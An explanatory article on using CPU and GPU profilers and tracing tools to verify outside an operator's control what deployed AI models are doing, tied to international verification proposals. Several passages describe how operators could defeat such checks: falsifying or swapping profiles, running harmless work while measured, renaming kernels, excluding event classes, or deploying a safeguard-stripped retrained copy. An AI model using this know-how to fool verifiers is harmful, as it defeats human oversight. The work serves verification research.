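# Hardware profiling and tracing tools as a way to inspect deployed AI systems

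## What profilers measure and what an outside verifier wants to know

A profiler measures what a processor does while other software runs on it. Chip makers supply profilers for their own chips. Intel builds a mechanism called PEBS (Processor Event-Based Sampling) into its CPUs. NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) run a large share of the world's AI, offers a library called CUPTI (CUDA Profiling Tools Interface) and two finished tools, Nsight Systems and Nsight Compute. Programmers mostly use these to find out why their code is slow. For some years researchers have also tried using such tools to work out from the hardware what an AI system is doing, without relying on what its owner says.

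An *accelerator* is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models, usually a GPU. The *host* is the computer it sits in, including the CPU, operating system and drivers. The *operator* is whoever controls the host and its software. The *verifier* is an outside party, such as a regulator or a foreign government, that wants to know what the accelerators are doing.

### How a language model runs on a server

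A language model is stored mostly as a very large set of numbers called weights. *Framing LLM Inference*, an online introduction to serving such models, calculates that 70 billion weights fill about 140 GB at two bytes each. Reading that much from a fast solid-state drive takes about 20 seconds, far too long to repeat for every question. Serving software therefore loads the weights into GPU memory at startup and keeps them there.

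When a request arrives, software on the CPU joins the user's prompt to any standing instructions and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The CPU then starts launching kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication. A single pass through a large model takes a great many kernels. *Daydream* (Zhu, Phanishayee and Pekhimenko, 2020) points out that the launches are asynchronous, meaning that the CPU puts a kernel in a queue and carries on without waiting for the result. So a log of when the CPU launched a kernel does not show when the GPU ran it.

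A GPU is an array of "streaming multiprocessors". Each has its own arithmetic units and a little fast memory, and they all share a cache and a much larger main memory outside the processor, according to *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language-model serving. The GPU's scheduler assigns each kernel's blocks of threads to multiprocessors as they have room. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on GPU memory, reports that a language-model kernel can have thousands of blocks, with hundreds active at any moment.

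The work then falls into two phases. In *prefill*, the GPU processes the whole prompt in parallel. It computes certain intermediate results for every token and stores them in the key-value cache, because later tokens will need them and, as *All About Transformer Inference* explains, the cache saves computing them again. In *decode*, the GPU produces the answer one token at a time. Every new token means another pass through the model: read the weights again, read the cache again, multiply, add the new token's entries to the cache. These stores get big. The weights of DeepSeek R1 take up 670 GB by *BOOST*'s figures, and its cache adds 1 GB per user once the text reaches about 32,000 tokens. (R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts.)

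Prefill and decode load the chip very differently, and a small calculation shows why. Define the arithmetic intensity of a piece of work as

I = operations performed ÷ bytes moved to or from memory.

Arithmetic intensity, I, is the number of operations a workload performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a critical value of I, equal to its peak operations per second divided by its peak memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Arithmetic speed limits workloads above that value, and memory bandwidth limits those below it. When a GPU decodes for a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition with each two-byte weight it fetches, so I is about 1. In prefill with a 1,000-token prompt, it uses each fetched weight for all 1,000 tokens, so I is closer to 1,000. The critical value for current data-center GPUs is a few hundred, so this prefill is above it and single-user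 decode is far below.

Serving many users at once narrows the gap but doesn't close it. One read of the weights then serves all the users, but each user has a separate key-value cache. The attention step, in which the model relates the new token to all the earlier ones, therefore remains limited by memory however many users share the machine, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. Someone watching the hardware can thus learn something about what kind of work is under way from two crude quantities, arithmetic done and bytes moved.

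Training adds two phases to this. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, each iteration starts with a forward phase, much like prefill, that runs a batch of examples through the model. A backward phase then computes gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error in the output. Finally, a weight-update phase changes the weights, which serving only reads. When training runs on many accelerators, they also have to exchange gradients, and common frameworks send each layer's gradients as soon as the backward phase finishes with that layer. The cycle repeats for days or weeks, or for months with the largest models. Training is less distinct from serving than it used to be, because much current training has the model write answers, which is decode, and then learn from their scores.

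### Counters, traces, samples and inserted code

A *performance counter* is a register on a chip that counts events, such as instructions executed or bytes read from memory. It gives the total over a period but doesn't record the order of the events. Zhu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's older profiler, NVProf, gave programmers the cache miss rate, memory throughput, core utilization and hundreds of other counters for each kernel.

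*Tracing* means recording each event with its time. A CUPTI trace of a training run has an entry for every kernel, with its name, start time, duration and the queue it came from. *Sampling* means recording only some events, at a fixed interval or after a fixed count. For example, a profiler might record which instruction the CPU had reached at every 100,000th cache miss. Sampling adds little overhead and gives a reasonable estimate of where time is spent, but it can miss rare events.

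*Binary instrumentation*, the most intrusive method, inserts measuring instructions into compiled code before it runs. For example, it can add an instruction before every memory read to log the address. The modified program may run many times slower, and its code is no longer identical to the operator's original.

Engineers built these tools to find slow code on machines they control, and using the tools fully depends on that control. Zhu and colleagues wanted to know which layer of a network each GPU kernel belonged to, but CUPTI is a general-purpose tool and its records don't include layers. They could have made the CPU wait for the GPU after every layer and compared timestamps, but that would have changed the run they were measuring. Instead, they edited the software frameworks that ran the models to log a timestamp for each layer, then matched those timestamps to GPU kernels through the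 CPU calls that launched them. This was possible only because they could edit the software. An outsider with the same CUPTI trace would have to guess which layer each kernel belonged to.

In ordinary use, a profiler does not have to guard against falsified results, because engineers gain nothing by falsifying profiles of their own code.

### Four levels of internal state

"What is this AI system doing?" can mean several things, and hardware readings are much better evidence for some of them than for others.

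| Level | What a verifier would ask | Readings that bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class of work | Are the accelerators training a model, running one (inference), or doing something else, such as a weather simulation? | The balance of arithmetic, memory traffic and traffic between chips |
| Identity and size | Which model is it, and how large? | The sequence and dimensions of its kernels; bytes read per token |
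| Place in memory | Where do the weights, the key-value cache and the individual experts sit? | The addresses that kernels read and write |
| Values and meaning | What numbers do those places hold, and what do they amount to: what text, what skills, what aims? | The contents of memory, plus some way to interpret them |

A verifier can learn something about a model's size from activity measurements alone, without inspecting its weights. Suppose a group of GPUs can together read 7 terabytes a second from memory and is producing 50 tokens a second for one user, one token per pass. Each pass then lasts 20 milliseconds, in which the GPUs can read at most 140 GB, so the model can't be reading more than that per token. A mixture-of-experts model could still be much larger, since it doesn't use most of its weights on any one pass.

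Counters are much less help with the last row of the table, because they record activity and not values. A counter that registered 140 GB of weight reads would show the same figure if every weight were different. If someone retrains a copy of a model slightly to remove its safeguards against misuse, the copy keeps the original's architecture. On the same inputs, the two can therefore run the same kernels with the same dimensions and read the same number of bytes. Counter readings would give a verifier very little to tell the two models apart, even though the difference may be exactly what the verifier cares about.

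Some hardware activity does depend on content. A longer answer takes more passes, and in a mixture-of-experts model the text determines which experts the GPU reads. Binary instrumentation is an exception among profiling methods, because the instructions it inserts can copy values as easily as count them. But even with a complete copy of the weights, a verifier would still have to work out what the model does with them, which no profiler was built to do.

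### What a verifier is trying to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what an outside party might need. It describes a *Prover*, a company or government that wants to show it is following agreed rules on AI, and a *Verifier* that checks. The paper starts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, partly to leave small users alone and partly because checking small-scale work would take more precise methods.

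The Prover begins by declaring, in confidence, what computing it owns and what it uses it for. The Verifier then has four claims to check:

1. The declared uses are accurate: the Prover really did the training or inference it says it did.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The known computing clusters are doing nothing large that the Prover left out.
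4. There are no hidden clusters.

If all four claims hold, no large-scale use can be breaking the rules. But a cheater needs only one false claim to go unnoticed and will look for the one the Verifier checks worst, so Baker and colleagues think the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of detecting that one false claim.

Hardware readings are clearly relevant to the first and third claims, which both concern what known machines are actually doing. They don't help with a hidden cluster, because nobody is taking readings there. They also do little to verify the second claim, which is about a model's properties and requires testing the model itself.

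How detailed the readings must be depends on the rule. If an agreement halts all further training at certain sites, knowing the class of work would give a verifier much of what it needs. But if a company may deploy a model widely only after it has passed a safety test, the verifier has to know that the model on the servers has the same weights as the one tested. A verifier with only counter readings could not detect the stripped copy described above. Baker and colleagues come to a similar view of workload classification, by which they mean using coarse measurements such as power draw to tell development from deployment. They think it could be a valuable supplement but is too coarse to fully settle any of the four claims.

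Counters do not record the values a machine processes, which is partly an advantage. Weights, training data and algorithms are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a Prover that feared losing them to inspectors would not agree to take part. A measurement that showed only what kind of work a machine was doing would be easier to accept. Whether real readings reveal so little is an empirical question.

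### Three degrees of cooperation

How much a verifier can learn also depends on what the operator allows. In the easiest arrangement, the operator runs the profiler and reports the results. Vendors designed their tools for operators who want to inspect their own systems. For a verifier, a profile supplied by the operator is just another declaration to check. The operator could edit the file, profile one machine and send the output as if it came from another, or run something harmless while the profiler was on. Self-reported readings therefore don't meet Baker and colleagues' requirement that methods work even against states determined to conceal a violation.

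The outside evaluators whom the leading companies admitted in the autumn of 2026 had much more access than this, but they too came by invitation and on the companies' terms. Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It then redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), conceded to a British parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. OpenAI brought in four organizations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the organizations'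 access was far narrower than the company had promised.

Under a stricter arrangement, the operator admits a measuring device that it cannot alter, such as a power meter on the servers or a tap on the network between them. The operator may worry that a device inside its data center could be built to spy or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple designs that both sides have vetted, with physical limits on how much data can leave. They also accept a loss of precision, because the chip's activity must be inferred from measurements taken outside it. Such devices are therefore best suited to rules under which a small undeclared fraction of the computing would not matter much.

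The operator may also give the verifier nothing, leaving only satellite images, intelligence work and whatever escapes from the building. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods can show the broad outline of another state's activities, such as how much it invests in computing and electric power, but that states have no reliable way to get detailed knowledge of one another's computations. An agreement could treat refusal as a sign of guilt, which Baker and colleagues note is how nuclear non-proliferation works. A verifier still has reason to want methods for this case, because there may be no agreement to invoke or a party may leave one, and intelligence gathering is the only approach on their list that a state might manage alone.

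## Event sampling on the CPU with Intel PEBS

In an AI server the CPU mostly does the host's work, but on phones and small computers it often runs the model too. With PEBS, an Intel CPU samples its own activity. It counts a type of event and, each time the count reaches a set number, writes a short record of what it was doing. The event might be a cache miss, where the data to be read isn't in the chip's fast memory and has to come from slower memory.

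### From counter to record

Intel (2023) describes the procedure in its *Software Developer's Manual*, and it is much the same on old chips and new ones:

1. The profiler picks an event and a number N, the count of events between samples. Intel's counters only count up, so the profiler starts the counter at −N. After N events the counter runs past its maximum value and returns to zero, which programmers call an overflow.
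2. On overflow, the CPU writes a record of its current state into a buffer in main memory.
3. The CPU sets the counter back to −N and carries on with the program.
4. When the buffer is nearly full, the CPU raises an interrupt, and the operating system copies the records out.

If the buffer fills before the operating system empties it, the CPU stops writing records until there is room, which leaves a gap in the profile.

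The contents of a record used to depend on the generation of chip. Intel (2025) has since defined a standard version, called Architectural PEBS, in a programming reference for its upcoming processors. Each record has a 16-byte header and a basic group of fields, and the profiler can ask for more groups:

| Group | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Basic | The address of the instruction, and the time |
| Memory | For a read or write, the address of the data and details of the access |
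| General-purpose registers | The integers and addresses the program was working with |
| Vector registers | The rows of numbers on which the CPU does bulk arithmetic |
| Last branches | The most recent jumps in the program: 8, 16 or a larger set number |
| Counters | The current values of other performance counters |

The memory group is the most useful for studying a model. Linux users usually collect it with a tool called perf. According to the Linux manual page *perf-record(1)*, perf can save the address of the data, a "weight" (for a read, its latency) and where the data came from, such as a cache level or main memory. For example, a record might show that a certain instruction read a certain address, waited 300 cycles and got its data from main memory. The chip has to support this, and only some events provide it. Software can also set a latency threshold, described in Intel's *Nehalem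 PMU Programming Guide*, so that the CPU samples only the slow reads.

### Skid

Without PEBS, a profiler relies on interrupts. When a counter overflows, the CPU interrupts the program, and the operating system records the address of the instruction the program has reached. But a modern CPU has many instructions in progress at once and takes a little while to stop. By then the program has moved on by a distance called skid. According to *perf/record*, a proposed addition to the Linux documentation, the recorded address rarely belongs to the instruction that made the counter overflow.

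A loop might load a weight, multiply it by an input and add the result to a running total. If the load misses the cache but the interrupt arrives during the addition, the profile attributes the miss to the addition. A worse problem for anyone studying memory is that the program may already have overwritten the register that held the load's address, leaving no way to tell which weight was loaded.

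PEBS mostly avoids this because the CPU itself takes the snapshot immediately after the instruction responsible, without waiting for the operating system. On some older chips, however, the overflow only armed PEBS, and the CPU wrote its record at the next event of the same kind. That record gave the address of the instruction after the one responsible, so software had to correct the address. Intel also distinguishes "precise" events from "non-precise" ones, for which it promises only that the record will describe some instruction around the time of the overflow.

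Linux users can request a precision level from 0 to 3. Level 0 allows any amount of skid, and level 1 allows a constant amount. Level 2 is a request for zero skid, while level 3 requires zero skid or randomizes the samples to avoid bias. PEBS generally supports up to level 2, and level 3 in special cases, according to *perf list*, the manual page on perf's events.

### A worked example

Take a core that makes a billion loads a second, and sample one load in every 10,000. That gives 100,000 records a second.

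An older 64-bit record format with memory details has 22 fields of 8 bytes each, or 176 bytes. The data rate is then

100,000 records/s × 176 bytes = 17.6 MB/s

for one core, which comes to about 63 GB an hour. A 64-core server would produce 1.1 GB every second. Nobody would want to store that for long, so in practice a profiler samples less often, or runs for a few seconds at a time.

The buffer greatly reduces the overhead of sampling. A 64 KB buffer, the size the Linux driver used for the older formats, holds 372 of these records and fills in 3.7 milliseconds, so the operating system handles about 270 interrupts a second instead of 100,000. If each interrupt took 2 microseconds, 100,000 of them would use a fifth of the core's time, while 270 would use about 0.05%. Writing the records also adds some overhead. Architectural PEBS allows buffers of up to 128 MB.

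The profile misses 9,999 of every 10,000 loads. This has little effect on averages, because a function that makes 1% of the loads still shows up in about 1,000 records a second, with a random error of around 3%. But the profile is likely to miss rare events. A function that makes only 1,000 loads each time it runs has about a 10% chance per run of leaving any record. A verifier could therefore use PEBS to estimate what a machine spends most of its time on, but not to show that some brief computation never took place.

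A fixed interval can also bias the profile. If a loop makes exactly 100 loads per pass, every 10,000th load is the same load in the loop, and the profile omits the other 99. Choosing a prime N, such as 10,007, avoids this.

### Few counters, and uncertainty about what they count

*Hardware Event Counters* (Lindsay, 2026) explains that a modern Intel or AMD processor offers thousands of different events but typically has only 4 to 8 physical counters. To count more events than it has counters, a profiler rotates the events through them, which is called multiplexing. With 24 events on 8 counters, each event is counted for a third of the time, and the profiler multiplies its count by three. This works well for steady workloads, but a burst of activity lasting a millisecond or two can be missed entirely if it occurs while its event is not being counted, or counted three times over if it occurs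 while its event is being counted.

Lindsay measured how quickly the noise grows on an Intel Haswell processor by testing whether the counts obeyed an inequality that should hold if the hardware worked as researchers supposed. Once 19 events were active, the test could no longer determine with 99% confidence whether the counts broke the inequality.

Even a noiseless count can be hard to interpret, because chip makers don't document everything their hardware does. Programs use virtual addresses, which the CPU translates into physical ones, sometimes by looking through a series of tables in memory (a "page walk"). A small cache saves part of this work. Researchers had assumed that the CPU checks this cache exactly once per walk, which would mean there can't be more cache misses than walks. But on Haswell there were sometimes more misses than walks, probably because the chip merges some walks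 and abandons some requests after checking the cache. Intel had not documented either behavior.

If a verifier tries to catch falsified readings by checking whether the counters are consistent with each other, an inconsistency might mean tampering or that the verifier has misunderstood the chip. In the sections of its manual on older processors, Intel warns that counter values are "not guaranteed to be accurate" and recommends them only as a relative guide for tuning.

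### Privileges and virtual machines

Ordinary programs can't set up the counters. According to the Intel manual, on the P6 family, an older line of processors, only software at the CPU's highest privilege level can do so, which normally means the operating-system kernel. Other programs may read the counters unless the operating system forbids it, and Intel expects a secure operating system to forbid it and offer a controlled substitute for direct access. Linux takes a similar approach. Its perf tool requests samples from the kernel and needs extra permissions to record what the kernel or a hypervisor was doing.

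Privileged software can also set a counter to exclude events from either applications or the operating-system kernel. Whoever controls the operating system can therefore leave all application or all kernel activity out of a profile, while the rest of the profile remains accurate.

On a virtual machine, or guest, access to working counters also depends on the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Linux lets the host count events in its guests, in itself or in both, but a guest cannot count events in the host. A verifier who rented a virtual machine on an operator's server could therefore, at best, profile only the verifier's own work.

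Older versions of PEBS were awkward for hypervisors to use, partly because the CPU located the buffer by a virtual address, which can refer to different memory in different programs. Architectural PEBS uses a physical address, so a hypervisor can collect samples from the whole machine in one place. It also has separate settings for each counter, to suit machines shared by several customers, and Intel promises that Architectural PEBS won't expose state across protection boundaries. In November 2025, Linux developers accepted Mi's code for reading the new records (Mi, 2025, *perf/x86/intel*).

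### Instruction-Based Sampling and Processor Trace

AMD's equivalent of PEBS is Instruction-Based Sampling. PEBS waits for an event, such as the 10,000th cache miss, and records the instruction involved. AMD's chips instead pick an operation after a set number of cycles or operations, before any cache hit or miss occurs, then follow it through the processor and record what happens to it. This gives a representative sample of everything the CPU does, but few examples of rare events. AMD (2026) describes filters for its Zen 6 processors that address this by discarding unwanted samples and starting again.

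Intel Processor Trace records which way a program goes at every branch, rather than sampling. The record is compressed, and software with a copy of the program can use it to reconstruct every instruction that ran, in order. An older Intel facility that stored a full entry for every branch slowed programs down by a factor of 25 to 30, according to Intel's manual. On newer processors, a performance counter can also pause and resume the trace, which helps keep it short. Processor Trace doesn't record data addresses. For a neural network running on the CPU, it would show how many times each loop ran, and therefore something about the sizes of the matrices, but little about the weights.

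### When the model runs on the CPU

When a CPU runs the model, the CPU's counters register the model's reads and writes. The best demonstration of how much this can reveal is *ProfInfer* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a profiler for language models on small single-board computers with Arm processors. The profiler reads running totals, whereas Intel's PEBS takes samples, but both use the same kinds of events.

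ProfInfer works with llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, checked programs run inside the operating-system kernel, to attach a probe to the llama.cpp function that carries out each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. This doesn't require modifying or recompiling llama.cpp. The probe reads counters when the function starts and again when it returns. One of them goes up by one whenever the last level of cache fetches 64 bytes from main memory. Multiplying the difference between the two readings by 64 and summing over the threads gives the amount of data the operation read.

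The probe also reads what the program passed to the function: the operation's name and type, the dimensions of its matrices, and the memory addresses of its inputs and output. If an input has the same address as an earlier operation's output, it came from that operation. If it matches no earlier output, it is usually a weight matrix. Zou and colleagues linked operations in this way to reconstruct the structure of three small models. In the attention part of each layer, Qwen2.5 performed an addition after each of three matrix multiplications where Llama 3.2 did not, and Gemma 2 had six more operations than Llama 3.2.

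The operation timings also varied with the text. As Llama wrote a 450-token answer, the time per token, around 120 milliseconds, rose by 4.5 milliseconds. Two multiplications that use the key-value cache accounted for nearly all of the increase, because the cache grows with every token. In a mixture-of-experts model with 60 experts in each layer, another probe recorded which four the model chose for each token. That model was too big for the computer's memory, and operations took longer when the chosen experts had not been used recently. Zou and colleagues concluded from the memory counters that the delay came from fetching those experts from disk.

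ProfInfer slowed answer generation by 1.2% to 3.7% on average, depending on the settings and the version of the tool. It sometimes lost about 0.5% of events when recording the model's full structure.

The counters gave only the memory traffic, page faults and stalled cycles of each operation. The names, dimensions and choice of experts came from reading llama.cpp's data, which was possible because its source code is public and Zou and colleagues knew where to find that data. With a company's private software, an outsider would first have to work out which functions to probe and how the program arranges its data. Zou and colleagues think moving the tool to another program takes modest effort, but they have in mind developers with normal access to the software.

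PEBS requires less knowledge of the software, because the hardware supplies the data addresses. If a model has a billion two-byte weights and an Intel CPU reads them 64 bytes at a time, each token takes about 31 million weight loads. Sampling one load in 10,000 gives about 3,100 records per token, or one for every 640 KB of weights. That would be enough to see roughly how much memory the model reads per token and to start reconstructing its layout in memory.

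Architectural PEBS can also record vector registers, so it could in principle reveal some of a model's weights. A CPU with 32 vector registers of 64 bytes each can hold 2 KB in them, or 1,024 two-byte values. During a matrix multiplication, some of these will be weights or products of weights. Because the CPU writes the record just after the sampled instruction, the record of an instruction that loads weights into a vector register will often contain both the weights and their address. A verifier with a reference copy of the model could then check a random selection of weights. This might distinguish the model from a retrained copy with the same architecture, which event counts can't do.

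Intel's list of recordable registers doesn't include the "tile" registers that its newer matrix instructions use, so the method would work only for values that pass through the ordinary vector registers. The records would also reveal some of the company's secret weights. At 100,000 records a second, the register contents alone would come to about 200 MB a second per core.

### When the model runs on a GPU

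PEBS is much less useful for inspecting large models, which mostly run on GPUs, because it samples events in the CPU's own cores. A GPU multiplying matrices runs its own instructions and reads weights from its own memory, and none of this increments a counter on the CPU.

PEBS can still observe the host's share of the work, from loading the weights at startup to launching kernels. The samples would show which functions in the driver and serving software were busy, and perhaps a rhythm of kernel launches that could let an inspector guess how fast the model was producing tokens. They would not provide a complete list of launches, because sampling skips most events.

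The samples could also easily mislead. Software sometimes waits for a GPU by reading the same memory location repeatedly until the value changes. A core doing this can make an enormous number of loads, and PEBS would fill its buffer with records of the waiting loop. The CPU would look equally busy whether the GPU was training a model, running one to answer questions, or simulating weather.

ProfInfer had the same limitation. For operations on the CPU, it recorded matrix dimensions and counter readings. For operations on a GPU or a neural processing unit (a small accelerator for AI), it could get the dimensions, because the CPU needs them to send out the work, but not the counter readings. On one of the GPUs, it also could not time individual operations because they were launched asynchronously, so Zou and colleagues had to turn on the GPU software's built-in profiling and combine its output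 with their own.

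## Tracing GPU work with CUPTI and Nsight Systems

A profiler that observes only the CPU can record kernels entering a GPU's queue, but not when the GPU runs them. On NVIDIA GPUs, the missing times come from CUPTI. Nsight Systems uses it to draw a timeline of what a program does on both the CPU and the GPU. (CUPTI can also read counters inside the GPU, but according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI*, an overview of the library, that may mean running the same kernels several times.)

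### How CUPTI makes a trace

CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. A program submits GPU work by calling functions in the CUDA runtime, which calls the CUDA driver, or by calling the driver directly. CUPTI runs inside the program, where it can intercept these calls. One way to load it is to set an environment variable, CUDA_INJECTION64_PATH, before the program starts. CUDA then loads the tracing library at startup, as eunomia-dev's *CUPTI Trace Injection Tutorial* explains, without any change to the program's code. CUPTI can also attach to a program that is already running, though not always reliably. In CUDA 13.5, NVIDIA fixed a bug that could freeze a program if CUPTI attached while several threads were launching kernels.

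CUPTI's *Callback API* lets a tool track CUDA calls on the CPU. The tool supplies a function, which CUPTI runs whenever the program enters or leaves a call that the tool is set to monitor.

The *Activity API* covers what the GPU then does. The tool gives CUPTI empty buffers, and CUPTI fills them with records of kernels and memory copies. NVIDIA leaves it to the tool to supply enough buffers, and CUPTI may drop records if they run out. In NVIDIA's list of fields, the record of a kernel includes:

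- its name
- the times at which it started and ended, in nanoseconds
- the GPU it ran on, and the stream (NVIDIA's word for a queue)
- how many blocks of threads it had, and how many threads per block
- the registers and fast memory it used
- a correlation ID

A tool can use the correlation IDs in a trace to match a kernel to the CUDA call that launched it, however long the kernel waited in the queue. According to *What does correlationId mean?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, every CUDA call gets a unique ID, and the record of any GPU work that results carries the same ID.

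eunomia-dev's *CUPTI Asynchronous Activity Tracing Tutorial* gives sample output for a tiny program that adds two lists of numbers. A copy to the GPU takes 512 nanoseconds, a kernel called vecAdd takes 3,166, and a copy back takes 614. The whole sequence lasts 18,502 nanoseconds, so the GPU sits idle for more than three-quarters of it. Engineers mostly use traces to find gaps like these.

CUPTI used to time kernels in software, which slowed the program somewhat. Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA GPUs, has a Hardware Event System that records these times in hardware. In its *Release Notes* for CUDA 12.8, NVIDIA describes the new times as more accurate and expects minimal overhead.

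### From records to a timeline

Nsight Systems arranges the records in rows on a shared timeline. Each CPU thread's rows show its CUDA calls, and each GPU's rows show kernels in blue and memory copies in red, stream by stream. According to NVIDIA's *User Guide*, Nsight Systems can also add samples of CPU activity from Linux's perf system and readings of the GPU's power and temperature every tenth of a second.

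CUPTI's records don't show which layer of a model a kernel belongs to, so Zhu and colleagues had to edit the software they were profiling. Programmers can now add labels with a small NVIDIA library called NVTX. If they mark the start and end of layer 7 in the CPU code, Nsight Systems displays the label above the kernels launched in between. PyTorch, the framework used to write many AI models, has a profiler that combines CUPTI's kernel records with its own log of operations, so a developer can click on a kernel and find the line of Python that launched it. Both methods need the profiled software to supply the labels or the log, because CUPTI alone provides only kernel names and numerical data.

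A default Nsight Systems trace may not show individual kernels. A pass through a language model runs hundreds of kernels, and launching them one at a time wastes CPU time. Serving software therefore often records the sequence once, as a "CUDA graph", and launches the whole graph with a single call. By default, Nsight Systems shows each graph as one item on the timeline. It can record every kernel in the graph instead, but NVIDIA warns that this may slow the program significantly.

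### The trace of one transformer layer

Language models consist mostly of a stack of nearly identical transformer layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part that processes each token separately.

The table gives an illustrative trace of one layer. The times are estimates, not measurements, for a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers to represent each token inside them. The estimates assume two-byte weights and a GPU that reads 3 terabytes a second from memory and does 600 trillion operations a second. The decode columns are for one user with about 1,000 tokens of text so far, and the prefill columns for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Real kernel names are longer than those shown.

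| Kernel | Purpose | Decode: blocks | Decode: time (µs) | Prefill: blocks | Prefill: time (µs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rms_norm | Rescale the token's numbers | 1 | 3 | 1,024 | 6 |
| gemm | Multiply by the attention input weights | 768 | 17 | 8 × 48 | 86 |
| rotary | Encode each token's position | 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 5 |
| cache_write | Add entries to the key-value cache | 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 3 |
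| attention | Relate tokens to earlier ones | 32 | 6 | 8 × 32 | 25 |
| gemm | Multiply by the attention output weights | 512 | 11 | 8 × 32 | 57 |
| rms_norm | Rescale again | 1 | 3 | 1,024 | 6 |
| gemm | Multiply by the first feed-forward weights | 3,584 | 78 | 8 × 224 | 401 |
| silu_mul | Apply a simple nonlinear function | 1 | 3 | 1,024 | 30 |
| gemm | Multiply by the second feed-forward weights | 512 | 39 | 8 × 32 | 200 |
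| **Total** | | | **164** | | **819** |

("Gemm" stands for general matrix multiplication.) The first gemm shows where the times come from. Its weight matrix is 4,096 by 6,144, which makes about 25 million weights, or 50 MB. In decode, the GPU spends nearly all its time reading them:

50 MB ÷ 3 TB/s ≈ 17 µs.

In prefill, arithmetic sets the pace. The GPU does one multiplication and one addition per weight for each of the 1,024 tokens:

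2 × 25.2 million × 1,024 ÷ 600 trillion/s ≈ 86 µs.

No memory copies appear inside the layer, because the weights and the cache are already on the GPU. Before each pass, the program copies a small amount of data to the GPU, made up of token IDs and some bookkeeping, and afterwards it copies back the ID of the chosen token. The big copies happen at startup, when the program loads about 16 GB of weights.

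### What a reader could infer

The layers are easy to count if the trace lists individual kernels. The same ten kernels repeat 32 times, once per layer, and then a few others turn the result into a token.

A reader can estimate matrix sizes from kernel names, launch dimensions and timing. In many matrix kernels, each block of threads computes one tile of the output, and the names of NVIDIA's library kernels often include the tile size. If the tiles are 128 by 128, a launch of 8 × 48 blocks means an output of up to 1,024 by 6,144. The 1,024 is the number of tokens, rounded up to a whole tile, so a 1,000-token prompt would produce the same launch dimensions. The 6,144 is one side of the weight matrix, and the decode time gives an estimate of the other. In 17 microseconds the GPU could read 51 MB, or 25.5 million two-byte weights, and dividing by 6,144 gives about 4,150, close to the true figure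 of 4,096.

This would not work on every trace. Some newer matrix kernels launch a fixed number of blocks, usually one per GPU multiprocessor, and have each block work through many tiles. The launch dimensions then depend on the size of the GPU rather than the matrix. A reader who assumed two-byte weights when the model used one-byte weights would also be off by a factor of two. The durations still give a rough estimate of how many bytes the model reads, and the startup copies give a good estimate of its size if the trace includes them.

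Prefill and decode are usually easy to tell apart. In the example, prefill runs once per prompt and takes about 26 milliseconds, while decode repeats the same short pass about every 5.6 milliseconds until the answer ends. With many users the difference shrinks, and serving software may mix the two phases in the same pass. The attention kernels are still a useful clue, because software often uses different ones for each phase.

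The trace contains no weights, text or activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer). When the GPU sends back a chosen token, the trace records the size and direction of the copy but not the token itself. A retrained copy of the model would produce much the same trace. Programmers choose the kernel names, so an operator who wanted to mislead a verifier could change them.

An operator would still have reason to be careful about what it let a verifier load. CUPTI's records omit the text of users' prompts, but a tracing library runs inside the program and could read its memory, including those prompts.

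### Tracing in production

Tracing every kernel continuously would produce about a terabyte of data a day from one GPU. The example model runs about 320 kernels per token and could generate almost 180 tokens a second for one user. At 200 bytes a record, that comes to 11.5 MB a second.

Du, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *LatencyPrism*, describe a system that avoids this by leaving detailed tracing off until something goes wrong. The system is meant to catch stalls in the middle of a chatbot's answer, which average response times tend to hide. At the time of the paper, Alibaba Cloud, where most of them work, had used it on thousands of accelerators for over six months.

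Most of the time, LatencyPrism collects only the size of the current workload and a few events in the serving software. From these it predicts how long each decode pass should take. The most important input is the number of requests in the batch multiplied by the length of their text, because that determines how much of the key-value cache the GPU has to read. If passes take much longer than predicted, LatencyPrism raises an alert and can switch on full tracing of Python functions and GPU kernels.

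The light mode reduced throughput by less than 0.5% and increased latency by less than 0.1%. Full tracing added about 7% overhead. Du and colleagues tested the system mainly on NVIDIA A100 GPUs running Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Predictions were off by about 6% on average. When they deliberately caused faults, the system caught 99.9% of abnormal cases and raised false alarms in 0.59% of normal ones.

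LatencyPrism can trace a running Python program without requiring operators to change their code or restart anything. It attaches to the program with ptrace, a Linux facility for debuggers, and records function calls with their arguments. It uses eBPF to trace operating system activity and CUPTI to trace GPU activity. Du and colleagues call this "zero intrusion", by which they mean only that the user has nothing to modify. They acknowledge that observing a program always involves some interaction with it.

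LatencyPrism distinguishes prefill from decode mostly by reading the software's own labels, such as the function name forward_prefill. For software not written in Python, it can look for repeating patterns in the sequence of GPU kernels, but with lower precision. An outsider without the source code would probably have to rely on these patterns.

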